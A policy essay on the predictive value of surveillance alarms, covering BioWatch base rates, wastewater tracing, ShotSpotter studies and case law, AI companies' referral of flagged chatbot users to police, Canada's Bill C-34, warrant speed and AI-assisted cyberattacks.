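Even an accurate sensor produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a network runs 200,000 filter tests a year, slightly fewer than BioWatch's 600 samplers would produce. Assume that one test in 10,000 gives a false positive, that there is one attack every 20 years, and that the network detects 80 percent of attacks.

- False alarms per year: 200,000 × 1/10,000 = 20
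- Real alarms per year: 1/20 × 0.8 = 0.04
- Predictive value: 0.04 / (20 + 0.04) ≈ 0.2 percent

About one alarm in 500 (0.2 percent) is real. If 1,000 people were near the site, and any attacker must have been one of them, the chance that a given person is the attacker is 0.2 percent divided by 1,000, or 2 in a million.

The assumed false positive rate is in a realistic range. BioWatch had 149 false positives in twelve years, which would be about one for every 18,000 tests if the program had always been its present size. The attack rate is a guess, and the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on it. With an attack every two years, that share would be about 2 percent.

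Suppose investigators then run a second test that confirms 95 percent of real attacks and 1 percent of false alarms. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it confirms 0.2 false alarms and 0.038 real ones each year, so 16 percent of the confirmed alarms are real. The table also shows the effect of a smaller candidate set.

| What investigators know | Chance the alarm is real | Chance for each of 1,000 people | Chance for each of 10 people |
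|---|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 0.2% | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
| Two independent positive tests | 16% | 0.016% | 1.6% |
| An attack certainly happened | 100% | 0.1% | 10% |

More testing can never raise anyone's chance of being the attacker above the figure in the bottom row. With 1,000 people near the site, that figure is one in a thousand, even when everyone agrees there was an attack. To identify a suspect, investigators need either a much smaller set of candidates or evidence about particular people.

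The second test also has to be independent of the first. BioWatch already runs additional tests before declaring a result, but it runs them on the same filter, and those tests confirmed all 149 false positives. Suppose that half the false alarms in the example came from a natural relative of the organism that triggers both tests. The chance of an attack after two positives would then be about 0.4 percent instead of 16 percent. A different kind of evidence would be more useful, such as a positive filter from another collector downwind, a live culture of the organism, or patients with matching symptoms.

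### Testing again before examining anyone

Even with a predictive value of 0.2 percent, a false alarm does little harm if laboratories resolve it before anyone investigates a person. Twenty false alarms a year across thirty cities is less than one per city. The initial alarm only has to be reliable enough to justify another laboratory test, which requires no suspicion of anybody. The evidence has to justify investigating people only after the whole series of tests is complete.

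This defense works for BioWatch because DNA on a filter can be tested again. Its weakness is the delay, but investigators can reduce the damage by preserving evidence without looking at it. US law, for example, lets the government require a communications company to keep existing records for 90 days while investigators seek a court order. If the alarm turns out to be false, the government never needs to receive the records.

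Repeated false alarms also affect how officials respond to the next alarm. After 149 harmless results, a committee could easily assume that the 150th was harmless too. But public health officials told researchers that they would lose credibility if they closed an airport or medicated healthy people because of a false alarm. They also worried that automatic detectors, which would test the air more often, would produce more false alarms.

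Radiation screening at US ports of entry is a case where a second test can work well. Vehicles drive between large detectors, which often react to harmless cargo. Ceramics, fertilizer and cat litter can contain enough natural radioactive material to set off the detectors, and a traveler who has recently had certain medical treatments can set them off too. Border officers call these nuisance alarms, because the radiation is real but there is no threat. After an alarm, officers pull the vehicle aside and use a handheld instrument to identify the radioactive material.

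When a radiation detector at a border crossing goes off, there is only one vehicle to check, so nobody has to search phone records to find the source. Border officers also have broad power to search vehicles without suspicion. If a similar detector went off in an open square, officers would have to look for someone who had already walked away.

Reducing nuisance alarms from radiation portals proved difficult. DHS developed a portal meant to identify the source of radiation as well as detect it, so that it would miss fewer threats and stop fewer innocent vehicles. GAO found that tests of the portal did not include enough of the materials that could hide a dangerous source. The portal failed its field validation, and DHS canceled it in October 2011.

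### From a sewage plant to one building

Investigators can use sewers to narrow down where a signal came from without learning anything about individuals. Sewer pipes branch, so a team that detects a signal at the treatment plant can sample the main lines that feed it, then keep sampling upstream along the line that tests positive.

In January 2022, researchers in Wisconsin found a strange lineage of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, in municipal wastewater. Doctors had not found it in any patient. The lineage descended from one that had last circulated in the state about a year earlier, but it had since acquired mutations resembling those of the omicron variant. Over several months, the team placed automatic samplers in sewer lines and manholes and traced the lineage to a single commercial building. The wastewater there contained up to 2.7 billion copies of the viral genome per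 liter. Most of the animal DNA in it was human, so rats or other animals were unlikely to be the source.

The researchers concluded that one person with a very long infection was probably shedding the virus. About thirty people worked in the building. Those who agreed to nasal swabs all tested negative, but a virus that persists in the gut may not show up in the nose. Stool samples would have been a better test, but participation was voluntary, and the researchers never identified the person. The lineage disappeared from the wastewater after January 2023.

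The tracing narrowed the possible sources from everyone in a sewer district to roughly thirty people, without using anyone's phone, medical or employment records. If one of those thirty was certainly the source, each had about a 3 percent chance of being that person, a far higher probability than the air filters could provide. Identifying the person would have required an intimate test of everyone in the building, almost all of whom had nothing to do with the virus.

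The tracing also worked because the source kept shedding for thirteen months. Someone growing a pathogen at home might pour waste down the drain only once, and the trace would be gone before investigators sampled the next manhole. Regular sampling at many points would help, but sampling close to individual homes would raise the privacy objection in *Kyllo*.

### Gunshot sensors in Chicago

Gunshot detection is the closest existing example of an environmental sensor that leads police directly to people. The best-known system, ShotSpotter, uses microphones around a neighborhood to locate loud bangs. Software flags sounds that may be gunfire, and a company employee listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. Fireworks are known to cause false alarms. The employee's review is a kind of second test, but it relies on the same recording. The sound itself has faded and can't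 be sampled again, so the next test is usually to send armed officers to the scene.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined police responses to gunshot alerts. Between January 1, 2020, and May 31, 2021, police responded to 50,176 alerts and recorded evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556 cases. That is 9.1 percent of all the alerts, or 10.9 percent of those for which police recorded an outcome.

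These figures set a rough lower limit on how often there was gunfire. The true share could be much higher, because someone may fire a gun and drive away, leaving no casings or witnesses that officers can find. The figures therefore do not show that nine alerts in ten were false, but they are a fairly good measure of how often an alert leads officers to evidence they can use, which matters more for a two-step design.

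The inspector general could match 1,056 alerts, or 2.1 percent, to at least one documented stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people in connection with those alerts. The table shows how many of the 1,056 led to each outcome.

| At least one | Alerts | Share of alerts with a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pat-down | 825 | 78% |
| Search | 342 | 32% |
| Arrest | 244 | 23% |
| Gun recovered | 152 | 14% |

Officers patted someone down after more than three-quarters of these alerts but found a gun after only one in seven. The true number of stops was probably higher, because officers often recorded stops under a different event number and may not have documented some at all.

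The case reports show that a stop can be only loosely connected to an alert. In one, officers responding to a single gunshot stopped a man they saw walk out from beside a building. They noticed bulges in his pockets, patted him down, found an open can of alcohol and a crack pipe, and arrested him for possessing drugs. The report mentions no evidence that he had fired a gun. In another, officers on their way to an alert stopped a speeding car and found a loaded pistol under the driver's seat.

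Being at the scene of an alert can be dangerous even for someone the police never charge. PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* notes that an alert in March 2021 started a series of events that ended with a Chicago police officer killing a 13-year-old boy.

### When old alarms become evidence

The inspector general's most important finding for the two-step design was that officers sometimes cited the general frequency of alerts in an area, rather than a particular alert, as a reason to stop someone or pat them down. The office found 1,366 other stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match an alert by number, and it read a random sample of 72. Officers cited the frequency of alerts in 10 of them, and only one of those 10 stops led to an arrest.

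One officer described patrolling "an area known for its high volume of Shot Spotter notifications" and patting a man down partly for that reason. The sample shows that some officers had begun to treat past alarms as evidence against whoever was nearby. It is too small to show how common the practice was, and it covered only reports that mentioned the system, so the 14 percent figure can't be applied to all stops in Chicago.

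In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court held that being in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop but may count as one factor. A neighborhood with many sensors will record many alerts, and officers may treat these as proof that it is a high-crime area even if nobody confirmed most of them. False alarms therefore do lasting harm unless police keep them out of later decisions. BioWatch would present the same problem if agents treated a neighborhood as suspicious because its soil contained a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularemia.

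Newer research on gunshot alerts is also discouraging. In a 2024 audit, New York City's comptroller found that police had confirmed shootings after only 13 percent of the 940 alerts in June 2023. Eric Piza and colleagues found that police in Kansas City and Chicago collected more ballistic evidence where there were gunshot sensors, but shootings did not fall.

Older studies in the inspector general's report reached similar conclusions. In St. Louis, police responded to 80 percent more reports of gunfire after the city installed sensors, but crime did not fall significantly. A comparison of 68 large metropolitan counties found that sensors had no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. But a study in Washington, D.C., found that residents called 911 after only 12.4 percent of the shootings that sensors detected, so sensors may alert police to gunfire they would otherwise never hear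 about.

### What judges think an alert proves

Courts have mostly allowed police to count an alert toward the reasonable suspicion that *Terry v. Ohio* requires, as long as they also have other grounds. In *United States v. Rickmon*, Judge Flaum (2020) of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, concluded that the officers in that case could stop a car partly because it was coming from the source of an alert.

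Midpage's *United States v. Terrill Rickmon* describes facts that were unusually favorable to the police. At about 4:40 a.m., ShotSpotter reported gunfire on a block in Peoria, Illinois, and 911 callers said that cars were leaving and a man was running north. An officer arrived about five and a half minutes after the first alert and saw a single car driving away. Rickmon, a passenger, had been shot in the leg, and police later found a pistol under his seat. The street was a dead end, so the time and place of the alert left the officer with very few people to consider.

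Lexipol's *United States v. Rickmon* explains that the court treated a ShotSpotter alert like an anonymous tip, which may add to an officer's suspicion but carries less weight than an eyewitness account. The court did not decide how reliable ShotSpotter is. The panel was divided, and the law journal article *Bang!* criticizes the majority for treating the sound of gunfire as an emergency that justified the stop. The article argues that police increasingly use alerts to create reasonable suspicion where there is none.

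The Pennsylvania Supreme Court also upheld a stop in *Commonwealth v. Foster*, relying on all the circumstances together. Two alerts had reported five shots near an address in Pittsburgh at about 2 a.m., and an officer who went there detained a man he encountered. The Innocence Project (2025), which works to free wrongly convicted people, had argued in a brief that alerts lead to evidence of gun crimes too rarely to count as reliable without corroboration. It also objected that cities place the sensors disproportionately in communities of color, where the resulting stops could reinforce racial profiling.

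These rulings do not require police to establish the system's predictive value, which is the most useful figure for judging an alarm. A court can measure the error rate of a sensor network, unlike that of an anonymous tipster. A judge could ask what share of alerts in similar circumstances had led to evidence of gunfire, and how many people were near each one. The police cannot answer without good records of failed alerts, and Chicago had no recorded outcome for one alert in six.

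In *State v. Nimmer* (2022), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld another stop after an alert. Three justices wrote in a concurrence that the alert had no special weight, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022). Three others thought that police need less suspicion when the suspected crime is more serious, as the Seventh Circuit had in *Rickmon*.

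That sliding scale would matter most for biological alarms. Few crimes are graver than releasing a pathogen, so officers would need the least suspicion to act on these alarms, even though they have been wrong every time. Officers could also apply that low standard to a crowd of thousands instead of one car on a dead-end street.

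## When the alarm is about a user of an AI system

When a gunshot sensor goes off, police learn the location but still have to work out who was there. When software flags a conversation with a chatbot, the company running the chatbot knows which account it came from and can often connect the account to a name. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both use software to look for dangerous conversations. Their employees review the flagged conversations, and the companies report some users to the police. The companies avoid the hardest part of the two-step design, getting from an alarm to a person, but only because their software examines what every user writes.

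### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's process has four stages, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognize known files.
2. Trained reviewers assess what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behavior. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. Users can appeal.
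3. Investigators look more closely at a limited number of serious cases and rate the risk against set criteria.
4. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others," OpenAI notifies the police. Mental health and behavioral experts advise on difficult cases.

Most cases end with a ban or another measure that only the user hears about. A ban is a form of containment, while a report to the police can start a targeted investigation. The company can tell the police who the user is without a judge's approval, so its own criteria determine when that happens, instead of a legal threshold as in the two-step design.

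### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself, Fraser Valley Today reported. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025. Employees debated whether to tell Canadian police, and the company's leadership decided the conversations did not meet its threshold, according to Owen and Hayes (2026) in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a McGill University policy brief. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

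O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that in June the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" in the account. An earlier statement of the policy, quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*, set a similar standard, "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others." OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the same account today, it would refer it to the police.

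That assurance is easy to give in hindsight. The timing of the change is more troubling, because OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so probably before the attack. If it had then reviewed the accounts it had already banned, it might have alerted the police in time. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review.

Investigators would have had about eight months, far longer than they get after most alarms. They never got the lead, partly because the threshold for referral required the violence to be imminent. That requirement screens out people who are still months away from acting, whom investigators have the best chance of stopping. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented this attack, since police might have found no crime and no grounds for a search.

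The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT either. OpenAI had a system for recognizing banned users who come back, but it found her second account only after her name became public. A banned user can also switch to another company's chatbot. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, de Mello Barreto (2025) therefore sees a need for a central reporting system through which AI companies could warn one another.

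### Arrests in Florida and Brazil

The Florida case moved much faster. On September 26, 2026, a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, Anthropic's reviewers reported them, and deputies arrested her at home without incident. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that prosecutors had charged her with a felony by September 30. Her arraignment was set for November 2.

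The criminal charge came only four days after the first message, partly because the messages themselves were the alleged crime. The Florida law covers written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, so police did not need evidence that she was preparing one. The arrest is therefore weak evidence that she was dangerous. According to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like a "diary." Her lawyer may well ask whether someone can threaten a sheriff's office in a message she never expected the sheriff to see.

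*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case in Brazil in which police arrested a 36-year-old farmer. They accused him of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man denies guilt, and the court process is unfinished, but he has already spent 54 days in custody. He now wears an electronic bracelet and may not go near his son. His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages and left out ChatGPT's replies.

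If that is true, it is a serious gap, because the replies might show that he was writing a story, or that the chatbot had steered him toward violence. A referral should include enough of the conversation for police to judge what it meant, even though a fuller record exposes more of the user's private life.

### How many referrals prove unfounded

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that the company did not say which countries they went to, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI also has not said how many proved unfounded, so outsiders cannot estimate how often its alarms are correct.

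The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports of the arrest in Brazil and a cyberstalking case in Florida. The Brazilian case cannot have been one of the 200. The man left custody on August 13 after 54 days, so police must have detained him in June, before the quarter began.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, but the company has not committed to publishing any particular figures. If police visit someone who then does nothing, even good records may not show whether they prevented an attack or bothered a harmless person. OpenAI could at least publish how often police found a weapon, a written plan or a potential victim whom the user had already approached.

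In the first half of 2026, governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for user data and 146 requests for the content of conversations, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. If the third quarter was typical, OpenAI volunteers information about possible violence far more often than governments make emergency requests. In the same six months, it also sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, about 700 a day, to the national clearinghouse for such material, as US law requires.

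### Why companies can report users without a warrant

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts US companies' access to users' communications, with several exceptions. A company may look at messages with users' consent, in the ordinary course of business, or to protect its own rights and property. It may also make an emergency disclosure, which de Mello Barreto describes as telling police about a communication when the company reasonably believes there is an immediate danger of death or serious injury. The law does not clearly oblige companies to report such threats.

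This exception fits the Florida case better than Tumbler Ridge, where the danger was eight months away. Companies that want to report earlier may have to rely on their users' consent. Anthropic's privacy policy, which Constantin quotes, allows disclosure that is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property," and does not require the harm to be imminent. But lawyers often question whether people truly consent to privacy policies that most users never read.

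The Fourth Amendment is less of an obstacle, because it restrains only the government. Under the private search doctrine, police may generally use what a company found in its own search. They may look again at what its employees have already seen, but usually need a warrant to go further. The amendment does apply to the company's search if the government encouraged or took part in it so heavily that the company was acting on the government's behalf.

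Judges have had to decide whether a reporting law crosses that line. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but not to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that this requirement did not make the companies agents of the government, writing that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" (quoted in de Mello Barreto).

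Congress could probably require AI companies to report threats they discover. A law that also made them scan every conversation would be much easier to challenge. But a duty to report only what a company finds gives it a reason to stop looking. Meta, for example, reports abusive images on public Facebook pages but cannot detect them in WhatsApp messages, which it encrypts by default.

### The Bank Secrecy Act as a model

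The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 goes further by requiring banks to keep records of their customers' identities and transactions, and to report transactions above certain amounts. When the Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), it gave weight to three features: the government needed legal process to obtain the records, the duties covered only certain kinds of transactions, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement.

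De Mello Barreto suggests how a similar law might work for AI. Software would look only for specific signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon or hack critical infrastructure. Companies could not send the government unflagged conversations in bulk, and they would have to delete the data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it. Police could not use the data to prosecute lesser offenses they happened to discover. An independent board would check that the monitoring did not expand, and users could sue if someone misused their data.

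A law this narrow would probably not have covered the cases in Tumbler Ridge, Florida and Brazil, since none involved a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It would suit the threats Bostrom worries about but do little against shootings.

Conversations with a chatbot also reveal much more than bank transactions. De Mello Barreto argued in 2025 that *Carpenter* might require stronger safeguards for these conversations than the Court accepted for banks in 1974. *Chatrie* has since strengthened that argument because Justice Kagan rejected the comparison with bank records.

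The banking system also shows how large mandatory reporting can become. Banks and other financial firms must file suspicious activity reports on transactions that may involve crime. They filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Treasury bureau that collects them. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks that would like to file fewer reports, said that among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of reports. That figure understates how much the reports are used, because it leaves out investigators who search the database without contacting the bank. But banks have an incentive to report too much, since they can get into trouble for missing a suspicious transaction and rarely do for reporting a harmless one. AI companies would have the same incentive if a law punished them only for failing to report.

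### Canada's response

On June 10, 2026, the Canadian government introduced a bill that covers chatbots as well as social media. JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) calls the bill's rules on disclosing police notifications a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI faces lawsuits for not alerting the police, but it is uncertain whether existing law required it to.

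Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when companies "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because the risk would not have to be imminent. But the bill itself does not require companies to notify anyone about such content. They would have to tell the commission what criteria they use, "if any," how often they notified police, and which agencies they told. Much of this would become public, apart from the circumstances of each case and anything that could harm an investigation. Companies would not have to report how many referrals proved unfounded unless later regulations required it.

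Like the US law in *Rosenow*, the bill also states that it does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. But another clause requires the chatbot to respond if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. It must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. It can do that only if software is checking what users write, although no employee would have to see the conversation.

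The bill would require social media companies to keep violent or terrorist content for a year after removing it, but it has no matching rule for conversations with chatbots. If a company banned a user and then deleted the conversations, police who became suspicious six months later might find nothing left to request with a warrant.

In a statement from the Government of British Columbia (2026), the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of the "clear national reporting threshold" the province had asked for. Marc Miller, the federal minister responsible, told her the guidelines would deal with this. Miller appeared before a House of Commons committee in late November to support the bill, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), so the threshold could still change.

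### Whether this is targeted investigation

There is a good case that it is. Software discards nearly all conversations without showing them to anyone. Employees review the ones it flags, and the police learn about a few hundred people a year out of hundreds of millions of users. That resembles a filtered dragnet. Unlike an air sample, the evidence is also about a particular person. A man who describes how he will kill his son has given police a much better reason to investigate him than someone who walked past a monitor on the National Mall.

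However, the alarm goes off only because software has examined what every user wrote, without evidence against any of them. Unlike an air filter, which samples bacteria, this software processes confessions, fantasies, medical worries and drafts of novels. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and they may stop if they think the police could read them. The arrangement is closer to Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, where software also screens everyone first. The main differences are that a private company does the watching, the watching covers only one service, and people can choose not to use that service.

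The scan is therefore hard to describe as environmental sensing, even though the investigation that follows may be well targeted. Whether that investigation stays well targeted depends on a threshold that the company sets and can change without asking a court. OpenAI loosened its criteria after consulting experts, and its users had no vote. A judge might have approved the change, but would have had to give reasons that a defendant could challenge.

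### What a lower threshold gains and costs

After Tumbler Ridge, it is natural to want companies to report more. The effect of more reporting depends on how many of the extra people referred are dangerous. Suppose software flags 50 people in a year who will go on to attack someone. A strict threshold for referral produces 800 referrals, roughly OpenAI's recent pace, and includes 20 of the 50. A looser threshold produces 8,000 referrals and includes 35. Apart from the 800, these numbers are invented.

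| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 800 | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| Future attackers referred | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Referrals per future attacker | 40 | about 230 | 480 |

The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to loosen the threshold. One in 40 of the original referrals concerns a real attacker, compared with one in 480 of the additional ones. If police spend ten hours on each referral, they spend 4,800 hours for every extra attacker, or about two and a half years of one officer's work. Many people would think that worthwhile if the police then prevented a mass shooting.

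The greater harm is to the other 7,185 people. Some would get a polite phone call, and others would find armed officers at the door, perhaps during a mental health crisis. Urgent referrals might have to wait behind thousands of weak ones, as new cases waited behind old ones in England's contact tracing backlog. And if people with violent thoughts learned not to share them with chatbots, the software would flag fewer of the 50.

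Companies can also act on weaker evidence without involving the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. It has also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which a user seems fixated on hurting someone, and that it may pause the account if this keeps happening (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). A parent who learns of the problem months before an attack may be able to do more than a detective who cannot yet get a warrant. But ending a conversation or closing an account also warns a user who really is planning an attack.

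### Models on users' own machines

None of this works if the user runs the model at home. De Mello Barreto notes that companies could move from online services to models that run on users' devices, and that some are working on ways to process encrypted conversations without decrypting them. In either case, the company could not read the conversations, so it would have nothing to report. Bill C-34 would not cover models that run on users' devices, because it defines a chatbot service as one that "communicates over the Internet."

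People who make threats on impulse will probably keep using the chatbot they already have. Careful attackers have good reason to switch, and each publicized arrest reminds them of it. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on a computer disconnected from the internet can be nearly anonymous, although the Florida sheriff told AI users that they are "never truly anonymous." Police could still search that computer with a warrant if something else had first led them to its owner.

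## Whether investigation can keep pace with AI-enabled threats

An investigation prevents an attack only if it finishes before the harm is done. For the two-step design, that condition is a simple sum:

detection + confirmation + attribution + authorization + intervention < time to serious harm

Detection begins with the first trace that a sensor could register and ends when the alarm goes off. Attribution ends when investigators know which person or group to act against, and intervention ends when someone has stopped the attack.

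The slowest step largely determines how long an investigation takes. If attribution takes ten days and a warrant takes one, getting the warrant in fifteen minutes still leaves a ten-day wait. Some steps can overlap. For example, a phone company can preserve records while a laboratory is still testing a sample.

### How fast attackers move

The best measurements come from computer intrusions. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) tracks breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine accessed on a network to a second. For criminal groups, it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 minutes in 2024, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Its competitor ReliaQuest found an average of 34 minutes. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes, according to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*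 (2026).

Both figures come from vendors that sell fast responses to intrusions. The averages also cover only intruders who reached a second machine, leaving out any whom defenders stopped first. Still, the two companies' averages are within five minutes of each other, even though their customers differ.

Google's Mandiant business investigates breaches for affected organizations. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that when one criminal group breaks in and passes its access to another, the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The drop mostly reflects better planning rather than machine speed, since the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that such handovers occurred in only 9 percent of Mandiant's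 investigations.

Mandiant also estimates how soon after a patch is released attackers begin exploiting the software flaw it fixes. In 2025, the mean was minus seven days, meaning that attackers were, on average, using a flaw a week before the patch came out. A few flaws that spies had exploited secretly for months could lower this mean considerably, and attackers also exploit many flaws only after the details are public. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes one that attackers used within 24 hours of working attack code being published.

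Other intruders move slowly on purpose. The median intruder in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for 14 days, but the median was 122 days for spies and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities.

It is uncertain how much of the speed comes from AI. Mandiant attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organizational failures, and did not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. On November 3, 2026, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents but had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, however, the agency described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents.

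The NCSC's account of the attacks is less frightening than the headline of the article summarizing it, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The AI agents work faster than people, try everything and cost little, but they were exploiting familiar weaknesses such as a forgotten key or an unprotected interface. They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until someone designs a stealthier version. The agency judged that standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

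That last finding is an argument against relying on investigation at all for this kind of threat, because preventive security works without an alarm, a suspect or a warrant. But it describes the attackers of that autumn, and better tools were already on the way. On December 1, the NCSC called for a reassessment of risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, one with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC now wants organizations to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

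### How fast a judge can act

Police can sometimes get a warrant within minutes. In *Riley v. California* (2014), which requires police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone, Chief Justice Roberts noted that technology had made warrants quicker to obtain. He cited a jurisdiction where officers e-mail requests to judges' iPads and have received signed warrants in less than 15 minutes. The example came from one county in Kansas and involved drunk drivers, for whom the evidence is usually simple and the paperwork standard.

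Newer data suggest that judges can be even faster. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley (2025) studied more than 33,000 electronic warrant reviews in Utah. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, read and approved one warrant in ten within a minute. That is fast enough for almost any investigation, but it is also a reason to doubt how well the review protects people. A judge who has to decide whether nine phones out of nineteen deserve a closer look, as in *Chatrie*, should need more than three minutes.

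Collecting the facts for a warrant application takes longer than getting a judge's signature. The Virginia police applied for the *Chatrie* warrant 25 days after the robbery. Getting evidence from another country adds more delay. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer other countries' formal requests for evidence. Newer arrangements are much faster. Under the European Union's e-evidence regulation, which applies from August 18, 2026, authorities in one member state can order a company in another to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency.

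US law also lets officials begin some kinds of surveillance before any judge has approved them.

| Emergency power | What it allows | Deadline for going to court |
|---|---|---|
| Pen register | Recording who communicates with whom, but not what they say | Officials must have an order within 48 hours |
| Wiretap | Intercepting the content of communications | Officials must apply within 48 hours |
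| Foreign intelligence surveillance | Intercepting the communications of a foreign power or its agent | The Attorney General must apply within 7 days |

Congress already lets investigators use a pen register before getting a court order in certain emergencies, including an ongoing criminal attack on a computer. Another provision lets a network's owner invite investigators to monitor a trespasser there without a court order. Emergency surveillance for foreign intelligence has the longest deadline for seeking a judge's approval afterward, but it covers fewer people. The Attorney General must have facts showing that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and an American acting alone usually is neither. If the judge later refuses approval, the government generally cannot use what it collected.

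Police may also search a home or a person without a warrant if waiting would endanger someone's life or allow evidence to disappear. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to treat every blood test of a drunk driver as an emergency, even though alcohol leaves the blood within hours. One of its reasons was that many officers can now get a warrant quickly. As warrants become faster to get, police can therefore rely on the emergency exception less often.

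None of these powers helps investigators work out whom to investigate after an alarm. After an alarm on the National Mall, the Attorney General could have approved a wiretap within minutes if anyone had known whose phone to tap.

### How long it takes to find the attacker

The time needed for attribution varies by far the most. In the fall of 2001, someone in New Jersey mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. The letters killed five people and sickened 17 others. FBI agents and postal inspectors conducted more than 10,000 interviews and 80 searches over the following years.

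In August 2002, Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, a "person of interest." Agents followed Hatfill openly, and he lost his job at a university. He had nothing to do with the anthrax letters. The government agreed in 2008 to pay him a settlement worth about $5.8 million and then formally cleared him.

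Meanwhile, scientists had found four distinctive mutations in the mailed spores and looked for them in more than a thousand samples from laboratories that held the same strain. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced each to a flask kept by Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the same Army laboratory. More than a hundred people had access to those spores, so agents still had to rule out the others by ordinary detective work. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

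*Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (National Research Council, 2011) concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic evidence was consistent with their having come from the flask, but the link was weaker than the Justice Department had said. So after almost seven years, the attribution still rested heavily on circumstantial evidence, such as Ivins's unexplained late hours in the laboratory.

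Scientists would do the laboratory work much faster now. Sequencing a bacterium's genome was a major project in 2001 and now takes about a day. But faster sequencing would not have shortened the work of ruling out a hundred colleagues, and it might not have spared Hatfill, whom investigators pursued mainly because his career and behavior seemed to fit. An agency under pressure to name a suspect quickly is likely to make that mistake again.

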